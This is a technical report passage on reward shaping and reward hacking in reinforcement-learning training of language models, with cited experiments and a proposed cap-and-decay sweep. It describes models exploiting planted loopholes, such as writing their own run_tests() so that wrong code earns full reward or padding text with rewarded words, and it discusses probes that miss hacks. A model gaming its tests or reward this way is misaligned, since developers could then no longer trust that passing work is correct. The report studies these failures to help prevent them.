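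A hard threshold also makes the reward jump when the score changes slightly. In their experiments, Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore mostly used a softer form,

reward = B·σ(α(r − m))

where m is the threshold and α sets the steepness. With B and α equal to 1, this has the same shape as PAR with a single reference, except that the centre is the estimated threshold instead of the score of a sampled response.

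They compared it with a plain cap in two decoding methods. ARGS scores candidate tokens directly with the reward model, while controlled decoding trains a second network to predict the final score from an unfinished response. The table gives the average reward-model score of Qwen3-8B's answers to questions from Reddit.

| Reward used in decoding | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.95 |
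| Raw score | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Plain cap | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Sigmoid centred on the average score | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Sigmoid centred on the threshold | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The cap cancelled almost all of the gain in controlled decoding but caused no loss in ARGS, so these results only partly support the objection. They also suggest that the centre of the curve matters, since moving it from the average to the threshold raised the score in both methods.

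This table reports the same score that the decoding optimizes, so higher values could reflect reward hacking. As a check, Wang, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers. Across all their settings, the threshold method won or tied in about 67% of comparisons with the raw score and 70% of those with min-max scaling. These figures overstate its advantage because ties count as successes, so two equally good methods would each score above 50%.

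Another of their experiments supports the cap. They gradually increased the reward model's influence on ARGS, with the reward for each token either uncapped or capped at 5 or 2. Without a cap, strong steering raised the reward-model score, but the win-or-tie rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-4, fell below 40%. The caps lowered the score but gave higher win-or-tie rates, and with the cap of 2, no reward hacking occurred even under strong steering. A cap seems to reduce quality somewhat under mild steering but protect it under strong steering.

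They also prove that the KL divergence from the original model is at most TB/β for a response of T tokens. The factor T comes from applying the reward at every token. With B = 10, β = 1 and 128 tokens, the limit is 1,280, which permits almost any change. For a single reward on the whole response, as in PAR, the KL divergence at the optimum is at most B/β.

### Placing the bound on a learned score

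Wang, Lin and colleagues leave using their threshold in training to future work. Doing so could run into the same problem as the delayed sigmoid, whose centre was so high that the starting model's responses fell on the flat part of the curve. Decoding doesn't have this problem, since the model doesn't have to learn to move off the flat part. A designer who wants to raise the centre in training should check that a fair share of the starting model's responses still fall where the curve slopes.

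The designer can choose the ceiling by measuring where the reward model stops being reliable. This means collecting responses from several checkpoints of a trial run, grouping them by predicted preference and asking a separate judge, ideally a human one, how often they really beat the starting model's responses. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the two diverged at about 80%, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. A hard cap on the lead,

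min(r − r_ref, 1.4)

would then remove the incentive to go further, where PAR only weakens it. Fu and colleagues did not test a cap on the lead. It would have no floor unless the designer added one, and training could no longer prefer one answer to another once both had passed the 80% mark. If the reward model's rankings are unreliable above that mark anyway, little would be lost.

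## Testing a bounded term in a specification-gaming experiment

A designer can calculate the level at which a capped bonus should plateau, but real training may violate the calculation's assumptions. A researcher can test the prediction by planting a known loophole and observing how the model uses it. The experiment needs a task, a proxy reward that increases when the model exploits the loophole, a held-out true reward, and a control without the loophole. It also needs several runs that differ only in their random seed.

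### A loophole planted on purpose

Coding problems suit this kind of experiment because a program can check each solution against hidden tests. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on 992 LeetCode problems. They told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but did not show it the function, so the model could write its own. The reward was

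r = 0.5·(code compiles) + 3·(code passes the hidden tests or the loophole check)

where the loophole check runs whatever run_tests() the model wrote. A correct solution earns 3.5, and so does a wrong one with a rigged test function. An honest wrong answer that compiles earns 0.5. This proxy has a maximum, but as in the boat race, no cap can separate the solution from the exploit, because both earn the same.

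An earlier open benchmark trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps with this loophole either open or closed, using three seeds per condition. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. After training with the loophole open, it hacked in about 79% of its responses to the evaluation problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but replaced the test function anyway. After training with the loophole closed, it hacked in almost none. The behaviour was therefore not already a habit, and training on code did not produce it without the loophole.

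A control matters even when the trained model improves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a judge model's score as the main reward. They added 0.5 whenever a second judge found a planted feature, such as a "feel free" closing phrase. Training with the closing-phrase bonus raised the model's score on the HealthBench benchmark from 42.8 to 44.4, while the same training without any bonus raised it to 47.4.

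The researchers used the first judge's score to measure true quality. This score was not strictly held out, since it was also part of the training reward. However, two of the researchers graded a sample of responses by hand, and their grades differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Counting the exploit correctly

A rule for detecting the exploit can produce false positives. Metoyer initially classed a grid-world agent as exploiting the bonus if it repeated a rewarded event more than five times per episode. In an early round, this rule flagged all ten runs with a bonus that was given only once per episode. Replays showed that those agents were prolonging their episodes, not repeating the event for reward. Some agents trained with no bonus also exceeded the threshold, with a median of 5.69 key pick-ups, because they never learned the task and wandered until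 time ran out. A researcher should therefore compare the count with the control's and adjust for episode length.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It caught 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. Learned detectors can miss many hacks, so it is safer to test a cap on a behaviour that a program can count exactly, such as tool calls or uses of a word.

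A run without hacking isn't necessarily safe. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports no hacking in runs of 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the experiment it extends, but cautions that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The researcher should therefore also log task success and keep training until the control has clearly learned the task.

### How much identical runs differ

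In the open benchmark, most runs with a countermeasure either stayed almost free of hacking or reached hacking rates between 40% and 60%. One countermeasure removed the correctness reward whenever a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy flagged a hack. With this countermeasure, hacking averaged 15% over three seeds, but it became frequent in only one of the three runs, so the average doesn't represent any of them.

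A breakout was possible because hacking earned more on average than an honest wrong answer. A detected hack earned 0.5 and an undetected one 3.5, for an average of 0.8, while an honest wrong answer earned 0.5. In any run with enough undetected hacks early on, hacking could increase rapidly.

Deng and colleagues measured how much the onset of hacking varies between runs. They define onset as the first step at which at least half the responses are hacks, and ran each of eight training recipes with ten seeds. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the error averaged 23.5%. One recipe had an error of exactly zero, probably because its runs never reached onset and were all assigned the final step as their onset value. Without that recipe, the average is 27%. If onsets follow a bell curve, the error would be about a quarter larger with three runs in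 each group. Two identical settings with three seeds each would then differ by about a third in median onset by chance.

*SimHack* is a simulator that predicts onset without running the target recipe. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws responses, calculates their advantages and updates the probabilities for all problems, including those not in the batch. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the median onset for each of the eight recipes used with the 4-billion-parameter model, with an average error of 11.3%. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model.

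The simulator would be useful for choosing a recipe before testing a cap, but it can't yet predict the cap's effect because none of its runs varied the reward. A researcher testing a cap has to hold constant the number of responses sampled per problem and the order of the problems, since both affected when reward hacking began. It began earlier with more responses per problem and with easy problems first. Problem orders chosen with the simulator delayed it by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders.

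### What speeds up or slows down a bounded bonus

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tests about the simplest bounded bonus possible. The AI company trained Llama 3.2 1B to write short texts and secretly rewarded it for including an arbitrary word, such as "silver":

reward = (1 − w)·visible + w·hidden

Here visible is the score on the stated task, hidden is 1 if the word "silver" appears and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of the hidden reward. A second "silver" adds no reward, so the hidden term is a count capped at one.

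The model took up common words faster. In stories about an ancient forest, the share of responses with the rewarded word passed 50% after the following number of steps:

| Word | Share before training | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

With 128 responses per step, the untrained model wrote "Tuesday" about once every five steps. Even so, the word was in 47.7% of responses when the run ended at step 100. A researcher who stopped at step 50 might have concluded the bonus was harmless.

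The visible task also mattered. In a separate experiment, Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden word fixed and changed how it scored the task:

| Visible reward | How it behaved | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All checks must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
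| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The model took up the word "silver" fastest when the visible reward was out of reach or already at its maximum, as the earlier account of group normalisation predicts. The same account explains why banning the letter "v", an obvious countermeasure, made the model use "silver" more. The ban had made the visible reward harder to raise.

Telling the 1-billion-parameter model not to write about metals moved the takeoff from step 64 to step 41, possibly because mentioning metals made the model more likely to write about them. Prime Intellect reports one step count per condition and doesn't report how much the count varied between seeds, so the smaller differences, such as 47 versus 51, may be noise.

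Differences in the hidden reward within groups changed as expected for a bounded term. If a share p of responses contain the word, the variance of the hidden reward is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. In every run where the model adopted the word, the measured variance peaked when the share was between 0.34 and 0.58 and then fell towards zero.

Wang, Hao and colleagues used a similar all-or-nothing bonus, with four features and two datasets. They dated onset by two signs together: a widening gap between the reward with and without the bonus, and the planted feature spreading among high-scoring responses. In six of the eight combinations, the model began to hack:

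| Dataset | Feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing or polite closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. Features that already accompanied good answers began rising rapidly sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the answers. With only six runs, the evidence is suggestive at best.

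They also varied the size of the bonus, the closest published test of a ceiling's height under GRPO. On HealthBench, the particular words appeared in 20% of high-scoring responses at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, step 93 with 0.5 and step 80 with 1.0. Going from 20% to 60% took another 29, 18 and 20 steps, respectively. For the format on VerInstruct, bonus size made no difference, and all three runs reached 20% at about step 170. The 4-billion-parameter model produced that format only 66% of the time even when asked to, so it was probably limited by its ability to produce the format.

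These figures are harder to interpret because "high-scoring" means a total of at least 0.99, so with a bonus of 1.0 every response with the feature qualifies, however poor it is. Counting the feature in all responses would avoid this. The sweep also provides little evidence about where a count settles, because with an all-or-nothing bonus the feature can only level off once it appears in every response.

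### A penalty at three strengths

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, comes closest to a dose-response curve, although the study varies the weight of a penalty and not a cap. Xu used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Such a model can learn to guess from the wording of the question. To detect this, Xu shuffled the video's frames and asked again, counting an unchanged answer as a sign of the shortcut. The reward was

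r = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh

where a is 1 for a correct answer, f is 1 for the right format and h is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same after shuffling. On held-out questions, the runs levelled off as follows. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| λ | Unchanged answers | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged | Correct but changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
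| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The strongest penalty cut shortcut use by 0.43 and accuracy by 0.27. Xu argues that most of the lost accuracy had come from guessing. The last column gives some support to this, since correct answers that depended on the order of the frames rose from 4% to 17%.

The formula suggests a less favourable explanation. A correct answer in the right format that stays the same when the frames are reordered earns 1 − λ, which is 0 at λ = 1 and −1 at λ = 2. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. Both penalties therefore favour a wrong answer over an order-independent correct one, even if a single frame settles the question. At the rates in the last row, with perfect formatting, the average reward would be −0.165, so the model would earn more by getting everything wrong. The plateau at 0.48 is probably just the level the model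 had reached after 150 steps of training, rather than the optimum for this reward.

The preference flips at λ = 0.9, and Xu tested no value between 0 and 1. The decline looks roughly linear, but with only three points it would be hard to distinguish from a sudden drop at 0.9. The penalty also reduced the shortcut instead of only stopping its growth. Early in training, shuffling already left 75% to 78% of answers unchanged, and both penalised models ended below their starting level.

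The penalty's apparent effect also varied with when it was measured and when it was applied. At λ = 1, the share of unchanged answers first climbed to 0.89, close to the unpenalised run, and only later fell to 0.67. A measurement at the peak would have suggested that the penalty did nothing. Xu also added the same penalty for 50 steps at different points in the unpenalised run. The share fell to 0.60 when the penalty came before use of the shortcut rose sharply, but stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 when it came afterwards. Only the unpenalised setting has a second seed, which levelled off at 0.90.

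### Sweeps that come close

A few published experiments vary one setting, in addition to the bonus sizes on HealthBench and the caps on learned scores that Fu and colleagues tested. None seems to combine a cap, a threshold and decay.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) clipped a learned reward for school mathematics to five different ranges and compared them with no clipping. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% with no clear trend, and the paper calls clipping "a secondary design choice". It did not track any behaviour the model might have used to exploit the reward, so the result does not show whether the bounds changed such behaviour.

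*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) varied the strength of a length penalty from 1 to 30 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Responses generally got shorter as the penalty grew, but the best overall results came at a strength of 2. The researchers also tried GRPO but dropped it because normalisation magnified the penalty in groups where every answer was correct, and the answers shrank very quickly.

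*Diversity Over Frequency* included a bonus with a penalty for exceeding a maximum number of tool calls, but took that maximum from an earlier method and kept it fixed.

The contrast is starkest in Metoyer, where agents farmed the uncapped key bonus described earlier in every run. When each event earned a reward only once per episode, which amounts to a cap of one, none of 20 agents farmed the bonus and all of them solved the task. The two sets of runs came from different rounds of the study, so the cap may not be the only difference between them.

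### A proposed sweep of cap and decay

The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are predictions. It replaces the planted-word experiment's all-or-nothing bonus with one based on a count, an extension that Prime Intellect lists as future work.

The model writes short texts and earns

R = v + B(n)

where v is the share of the task's checks that the text passes and n is the number of times it uses the planted word. The bonus is 0.06 per use up to a cap N. In the runs with decay, it falls beyond the cap to 0.06·N·e^(−(n − N)/5). The KL coefficient β is 0.02.

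The untrained model should already use the word about twice per text, so that no run depends on the model first producing it by chance. The researcher needs to remove any check that limits repetition, such as the rule in one of Prime Intellect's prompts that no word may appear more than three times. The length limit also needs to allow dozens of uses.

Combining caps of 2, 5, 10 and none with decay on or off gives eight settings, or 24 runs with three seeds each. Decay has no starting point without a cap, so the three runs for that combination can instead serve as a control with no bonus.

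All runs should use the same prompts, problem order, learning rate and number of responses per prompt. The algorithm should not divide by the spread of rewards within each group, so that the size of the bonus affects the update in every group. The researcher should log the full distribution of n, the two parts of the proxy reward, the KL divergence and the true reward at every step. A judge model that is not used in training can estimate the true reward by rating the writing, and people can check a sample of its ratings.

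If the untrained model's counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 and do not affect v, the earlier formula for the optimal policy gives these resting points:

| Cap | Mean uses | Mean uses, with decay | Texts above the cap | Texts above the cap, with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 53% | 21% |
| 5 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 29% | 2% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 14% | 0.1% |
| None | 40.2 | – | – | – |
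| No bonus | 2.0 | – | – | – |

Before training, the researcher should replace the Poisson assumption with counts from real samples, recalculate the predictions, and write them down. Metoyer did this for each main round of the grid-world study, and 9 of 23 hypotheses failed.

At a cap of ten, the mean is nearly the same with and without decay, so the share of texts above the cap is the better measure. Decay has the least effect at a cap of two, because the whole bonus is only 0.12 and there is little to take away.

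If we ignore differences in the KL penalty, the earlier argument about lost accuracy implies that v should end at most 0.12, 0.30 or 0.60 below the control's v for caps of 2, 5 and 10, respectively. The theory gives no such limit for the judge's rating.

Several results would count against the theory:

- Without decay, the count under a cap of five keeps climbing, say to eight, although nearly every text already has five uses. The claim that a hard cap ends the incentive would then be wrong.
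- The three capped settings settle at the same count. The cap would then not be acting as a target.
- Decay does not reduce the share of texts above the cap.
- The uncapped count levels off near ten. Something else would then be limiting it, and the cap could not take the credit for the plateau at ten.

A count that stops well short of its cap would be less damaging, because it would suggest that training had not reached the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found this with PPO and GRPO.

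With three seeds per setting, a rank test between two settings can never give a one-sided p-value below 0.05, because six runs can split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Three seeds are enough for some of the other comparisons. The trend across the four caps without decay uses 12 runs, and the effect of decay can be pooled over three caps, so tests of both can give much clearer results.

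The shortcut reversed late in Xu's experiment, so each run should last at least 300 steps, and longer if the count is still changing. One of Prime Intellect's 100-step runs cost $0.64, so 24 runs of 300 steps would cost about $46, or somewhat more because the texts are longer. Ten seeds per setting would cost about $150 on the same basis and would be well worth it.

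## Finding out why a curve has gone flat

A sweep with a control can show whether a cap caused a plateau, but a single training run offers no such comparison. A flat curve in a single run has at least five possible explanations besides a low learning rate. The learning rate is worth checking first because many schedules lower it towards zero at the end of a run, which flattens every curve whatever the reward.

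### Five causes and a test for each

| Cause | Gamed quantity | Spread within groups | KL distance | True reward | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The term has reached its cap | At the cap or slightly above | Bonuses nearly equal, main reward may still vary | Steady once the main reward settles too | Can still rise or fall | Raise the cap |
| A KL penalty or other cost balances the bonus | Often below the cap | Bonuses still differ | Steady, above zero | Usually steady | Lower β, or the other cost |
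| Responses in each group score alike | Stuck where the ties began | Total rewards equal in most groups | Steady or falling slightly | Stuck, high or low | Change the prompts |
| The model has stopped exploring | Almost the same in every response | Small, with near-identical texts | High after a long climb | Stuck below what other policies reach | Raise the sampling temperature |
| The environment has no more to give | At a physical limit, such as the last step | Small | Steady | Anything from zero to the maximum | Lengthen the episode |

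Each test should start from a saved checkpoint and be compared with a second run continued from the same checkpoint with nothing changed. Otherwise, a slow drift that was already under way could look like an effect of the test.

The theory in the earlier sections predicts these patterns, but real runs will often show a mixture of them. The first two causes are the easiest to confuse because both can leave the gamed quantity and the KL distance steady.

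### Separating a cap from a penalty

The earlier model of a citation bonus shows how the two tests work. The reference policy averages two citations, the cap is ten, and b/β is the bonus per citation divided by the KL coefficient. When the designer raises the cap, the bonus per citation stays the same. The formula for the optimal policy gives these average counts:

| b/β | Before | Cap raised to 20 | β halved |
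|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 14.2 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 10.2 |

In the first row, the KL penalty limits the count, so raising the cap barely changes it. In the last row, the cap is almost the only thing limiting the count. In the middle row, both limit it, so a designer who ran only one of the tests would get a misleading answer.

A histogram of the citation counts may make the tests unnecessary. At b/β = 3, about 79% of answers have ten or more citations, compared with 3% at b/β = 1. If few responses have reached the cap, the cap can't be keeping the average flat.

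If neither change affects the count, the plateau may come from something else that lowers the reward, such as a penalty per tool call or accuracy lost to padding. Lowering an explicit penalty tests directly whether it is the cause.

### GRPO as a damped oscillator

*Predictable GRPO* offers a theory of the plateau that a KL penalty produces. It treats training like a weight on a spring moving through thick oil. The weight's position is the policy's average reward p, and its resting point is p*, where the push of the reward and the pull of the KL penalty balance. With e = p − p* for the distance from the resting point, and e′ and e″ for its speed and acceleration, the equation is

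M·e″ + C·e′ + K·e = noise

K, the stiffness of the spring, is proportional to β. The inertia M comes mainly from momentum, the share of each update that the optimiser carries into the next one. The damping C shrinks when the responses come from an older copy of the model being trained. The number of responses per prompt, G, affects only the noise, whose variance is proportional to 1/G.

All this rests on the assumption that the average reward alone summarises the policy, so two policies with the same average must develop in the same way, even if one earns its reward through correct answers and the other through padding. The assumption includes a single stable resting point above the reference policy's reward, which the paper takes from earlier theory. It is exact for a simple table of response probabilities and approximate for a neural network. The derivation also drops terms that matter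 only when the steps or the lag are large.

With a small learning rate, damping dominates and the reward approaches its plateau exponentially:

R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀)·e^(−λt)

R₀ is the starting reward, R∞ is the plateau and λ = K/C is the speed at which the reward approaches it. If λ is 0.01 per step, the remaining gap halves every 69 steps. A reward that starts at 0.30 and has a plateau of 0.80 reaches 0.55 after 69 steps and about 0.775 after 300. Since K is proportional to β, halving β roughly halves the speed, other things being equal, so a branch that tests the halved β may need about twice as long to settle.

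The exponential also helps distinguish settling from slow growth. In an exponential approach, the gain over each successive block of 100 steps shrinks by a constant factor. In the logarithmic growth that a sigmoid reward allows, the behaviour increases by about the same amount each time training doubles in length.

To test the theory, the researchers trained Nemotron-Mini-4B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. All three learned grade-school mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward and β = 0.005, in groups of 4 and of 16, with two seeds each. The fitted curve allows for a slow start:

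R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀)·(1 + ωt)·e^(−ωt)

The curve is steepest at t = 1/ω, when the reward has covered 26% of the distance to its plateau, and by 5/ω it has covered 96%. The fitted curve accounted for at least 91% of the variation in training reward (R² ≥ 0.91) in all six combinations of model and group size. As predicted, group size barely changed the plateau and mostly affected the scatter between runs.

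The fit describes the curves well but is weaker evidence for the mechanism. It takes the plateau from the data instead of predicting it from β, and other S-shaped curves might fit as well. The treatment of the slow start is also inconsistent, because the theory places these runs deep in the heavily damped regime, while the fitted formula describes a system on the verge of oscillating. With a typical momentum of 0.9 and no lag, the equation gives an inertial phase of only about ten steps. A much longer slow start probably has another cause, such as early groups in which every answer is wrong.

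None of these runs included a capped bonus. The spring equation suits a KL plateau better than a cap, because a spring pulls back from both sides of its resting point, while a cap only stops pushing upwards.

The theory does supply one innocent explanation for a reward that overshoots its plateau and dips. In a small simulation with eight possible responses, the researchers lengthened the interval at which training refreshes the copy that writes the responses. The reward went from a smooth approach to an overshoot and then to repeated oscillations. The predicted threshold is

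K × learning rate × refresh interval = 1 − momentum

With the simulation's stiffness of 0.12, learning rate of 0.30 and momentum of 0.80, the interval is about 5.6 steps. The oscillations stayed bounded because the rewards were bounded. None of the language-model runs came near this regime.

### Comparing the speed of training and held-out reward

*Predictable GRPO* diagnoses hacking by comparing how fast the training reward and the held-out reward approach their plateaus. Under the exponential law, −log(R∞ − R) rises in a straight line with slope λ, where R∞ is the plateau of the reward R. The diagnostic estimates this slope for both rewards over a moving window and divides the held-out slope by the training slope. A ratio near 1 counts as healthy, and a ratio near 0 counts as the signature of reward hacking. If the training reward halves its distance to its plateau every 70 steps and the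 held-out reward does so every 350, the ratio is 0.2.

Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat showed the signature with groups of four, with ratios below 1 throughout training. The cleanest run was the Qwen model with groups of 16, which had a ratio of about 1 over the middle 80% of training. Larger groups generally brought the two speeds closer together. Late in training, the ratio becomes meaningless because the training speed in the denominator approaches zero.

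I would not read the two flagged runs as established cases of hacking.

Both models improved on outside tests. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of the training problems, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat rose from 25.6% to 40.3% with groups of four, compared with 30.8% with groups of 16. Nemotron-Mini-4B rose from 9.1% to 19.5%. The held-out measurements were also sparse, taken once every 100 steps, and the fitted curve matched them poorly in most of the runs with groups of four.

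The diagnostic has two weaknesses that matter more for auxiliary terms. One is that its held-out reward applies the same grader to new questions. A model that pads its citations will pad them on new questions too, so both rewards rise together and the ratio stays near 1. For a capped bonus, a better numerator is the true reward, such as a check that the sources exist and support the answer.

The ratio also compares only relative speeds, so it can miss a large gap between the two rewards. If training accuracy climbs from 30% to 90% while held-out accuracy climbs from 30% to 35% at the same relative speed, the ratio is still 1. Plotting both rewards on their original scale shows the gap.

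### Ties, lost exploration and short episodes

The same experiments logged two signals that help diagnose the next two causes. One is the fraction of prompts on which every response earned the same reward, and the other is entropy, which measures how varied the model's word choices are. The fraction of tied prompts grew during training, most visibly for DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. That model also drifted furthest from its reference policy while its entropy fell. The Qwen model stayed close to its reference and lost the least entropy.

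*Predictable GRPO* interprets a rising KL distance as a policy concentrating on a few responses if entropy is falling, and as a harmless shift if entropy is stable. Entropy that falls after the reward has levelled off does little damage, but an earlier fall can stop the model from finding anything better.

Tied scores alone are weaker evidence of lost exploration, because a right-or-wrong reward also produces them when the model answers nearly everything correctly, even if its answers vary. Reading a few tied responses is a simple way to tell the two cases apart. If the responses reach the same score in different ways, the model is still exploring and the prompts no longer separate good responses from bad ones.

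If tied rewards stalled learning, new prompts that the model gets right about half the time should restore the spread in rewards and restart it. If the citation count stays near its cap while accuracy improves, both the cap and the ties were present. A model that has stopped exploring will tend to give near-identical responses to the new prompts too.

The test for that model is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely to appear. The designer can first sample a few hundred responses at the higher temperature without any training. If some score above the plateau, training at that temperature can reinforce them. If none do, better responses may still exist but be too rare to appear in the sample.

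This test can fail, as it would have in the text version of the boat race. Honest laps there earned no more observed reward than the exploit, so finding one would not have raised the training curve. Lengthening the episode would have been more informative. If doubling the episode length doubles the reward, as it would here, the curve was flat because the episode length limited the reward. The hidden reward would still be near zero, but it has to be measured separately to see that.

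### Whether to stop when the reward levels off

Stopping at the plateau is tempting because the designer can watch the reward curve without extra work and could then run fewer outside evaluations. Fu and colleagues recommend it for PAR, their sigmoid reward, because the win rate stayed high around the point where the reward began to saturate.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns that a flat proxy reward does not imply a flat true reward, and that the true reward may start to fall while the proxy is still improving. The warning covers optimisation in general, mainly prompt revision, and does not address PAR. In one example from a production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while precision at identifying defects did not change.

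Wahi also gives a small numerical example that can show when each side is right. A model chooses among five answers. The scorer gives the best one 0.80, close to its true value of 0.90, but gives two rare answers 0.92 and 1.00, though their true values are only 0.40 and 0.10. The table shows the average rewards at the optimum as the KL penalty weakens. The columns that cap the score at 0.80 were calculated for this report.

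| β | Proxy, no cap | True, no cap | Proxy, capped | True, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Without a cap, the true reward peaks while the proxy is still climbing, so anyone who waits for the proxy to level off stops too late. With the cap, both level off together, so the plateau is a good place to stop. The cap works because it is set at the score of the best answer, below the range where the scorer goes wrong. A cap at 0.92 would also produce a plateau, but the true reward would fall towards 0.36.

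Wahi's second scorer makes a different mistake. It gives 0.90 to the most common answer, even though that answer is worthless. The true reward then falls from the start of optimisation, and no cap raises it noticeably above its starting level. A plateau under this scorer can't be used to decide when to stop, because the best model is practically the untrained one.

The advice from Fu and colleagues is therefore sound when the reward saturates before the reward model becomes unreliable and an earlier run of the same set-up has shown that quality holds up at that point. These conditions failed in their own GRPO runs where Llama 3.1 8B hacked even PAR. The reward-model score kept rising from about step 1,700 to step 4,200 while the win rate fell, so no plateau appeared in time to warn of the hacking.

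Training on the raw score can be worse than training on a bounded reward. Fu and colleagues also trained Gemma2-2B with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. With the raw score as the reward, the score rose from 4.5 to 5.5 between about steps 15,000 and 17,000 while the win rate fell. The score then collapsed to about 1.7, and the win rate eventually dropped to 40%. With PAR, the win rate stayed near 74%.

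A reasonable compromise is to treat the plateau as a signal to evaluate, then use the results to choose which checkpoint to keep. The designer saves checkpoints throughout the run and, when the proxy levels off, has an independent judge compare the latest one with several earlier ones. If quality peaked earlier, the better model is still available. The designer still needs to run a few evaluations before the plateau, in case it never comes. Wahi adds that an evaluation set is no longer independent once its results have repeatedly influenced when to stop, so the final choice needs a set that nobody has used before.

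It also helps to plot the raw reward-model score next to the shaped reward. If the raw score keeps climbing while the shaped reward stays flat, the model is still changing.

### Measuring the pressure directly

The tests so far change something and observe the effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method that aims to measure the training pressures themselves. It is a formal framework for quantifying which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers from Apollo, an AI safety organisation, developed it with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested it across several training pipelines and models. They are mainly concerned with misaligned traits, whose cause developers could remove if they knew the source of the pressure.

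The method could probably confirm that a capped reward term no longer exerts pressure, if the trait is the quantity being gamed and the method can separate the bonus from the other pressures. This is an inference from the method's purpose.

A simpler calculation, distinct from Apollo's formula, shows what such a measurement would detect. If training could adjust each response's probability separately, the average citation count would change at a rate proportional to its covariance with the reward. That covariance is the sum of the count's covariances with each reward term, so the designer can calculate the bonus's contribution separately.

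Suppose eight correct answers have 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12 and 14 citations, and each citation up to ten earns 0.05. The covariance between count and bonus is 0.045, which is 28% of the 0.159 it would be without the cap. The bonus still encourages more citations, even though the average count is already 10.75, because two answers have fewer than ten. Once those two reach ten, the covariance is zero. With GRPO, the designer should compute the covariance using advantages instead of rewards, since normalisation can magnify the remaining effect.

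This check needs only the logged counts and rewards, and it can run at every step. Its weakness is that a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt also changes the answers to others. If the bonus's covariance is zero on every prompt and the count still rises, the cause is the main reward or habits that spread from other behaviour, and lowering the cap will not stop the rise.
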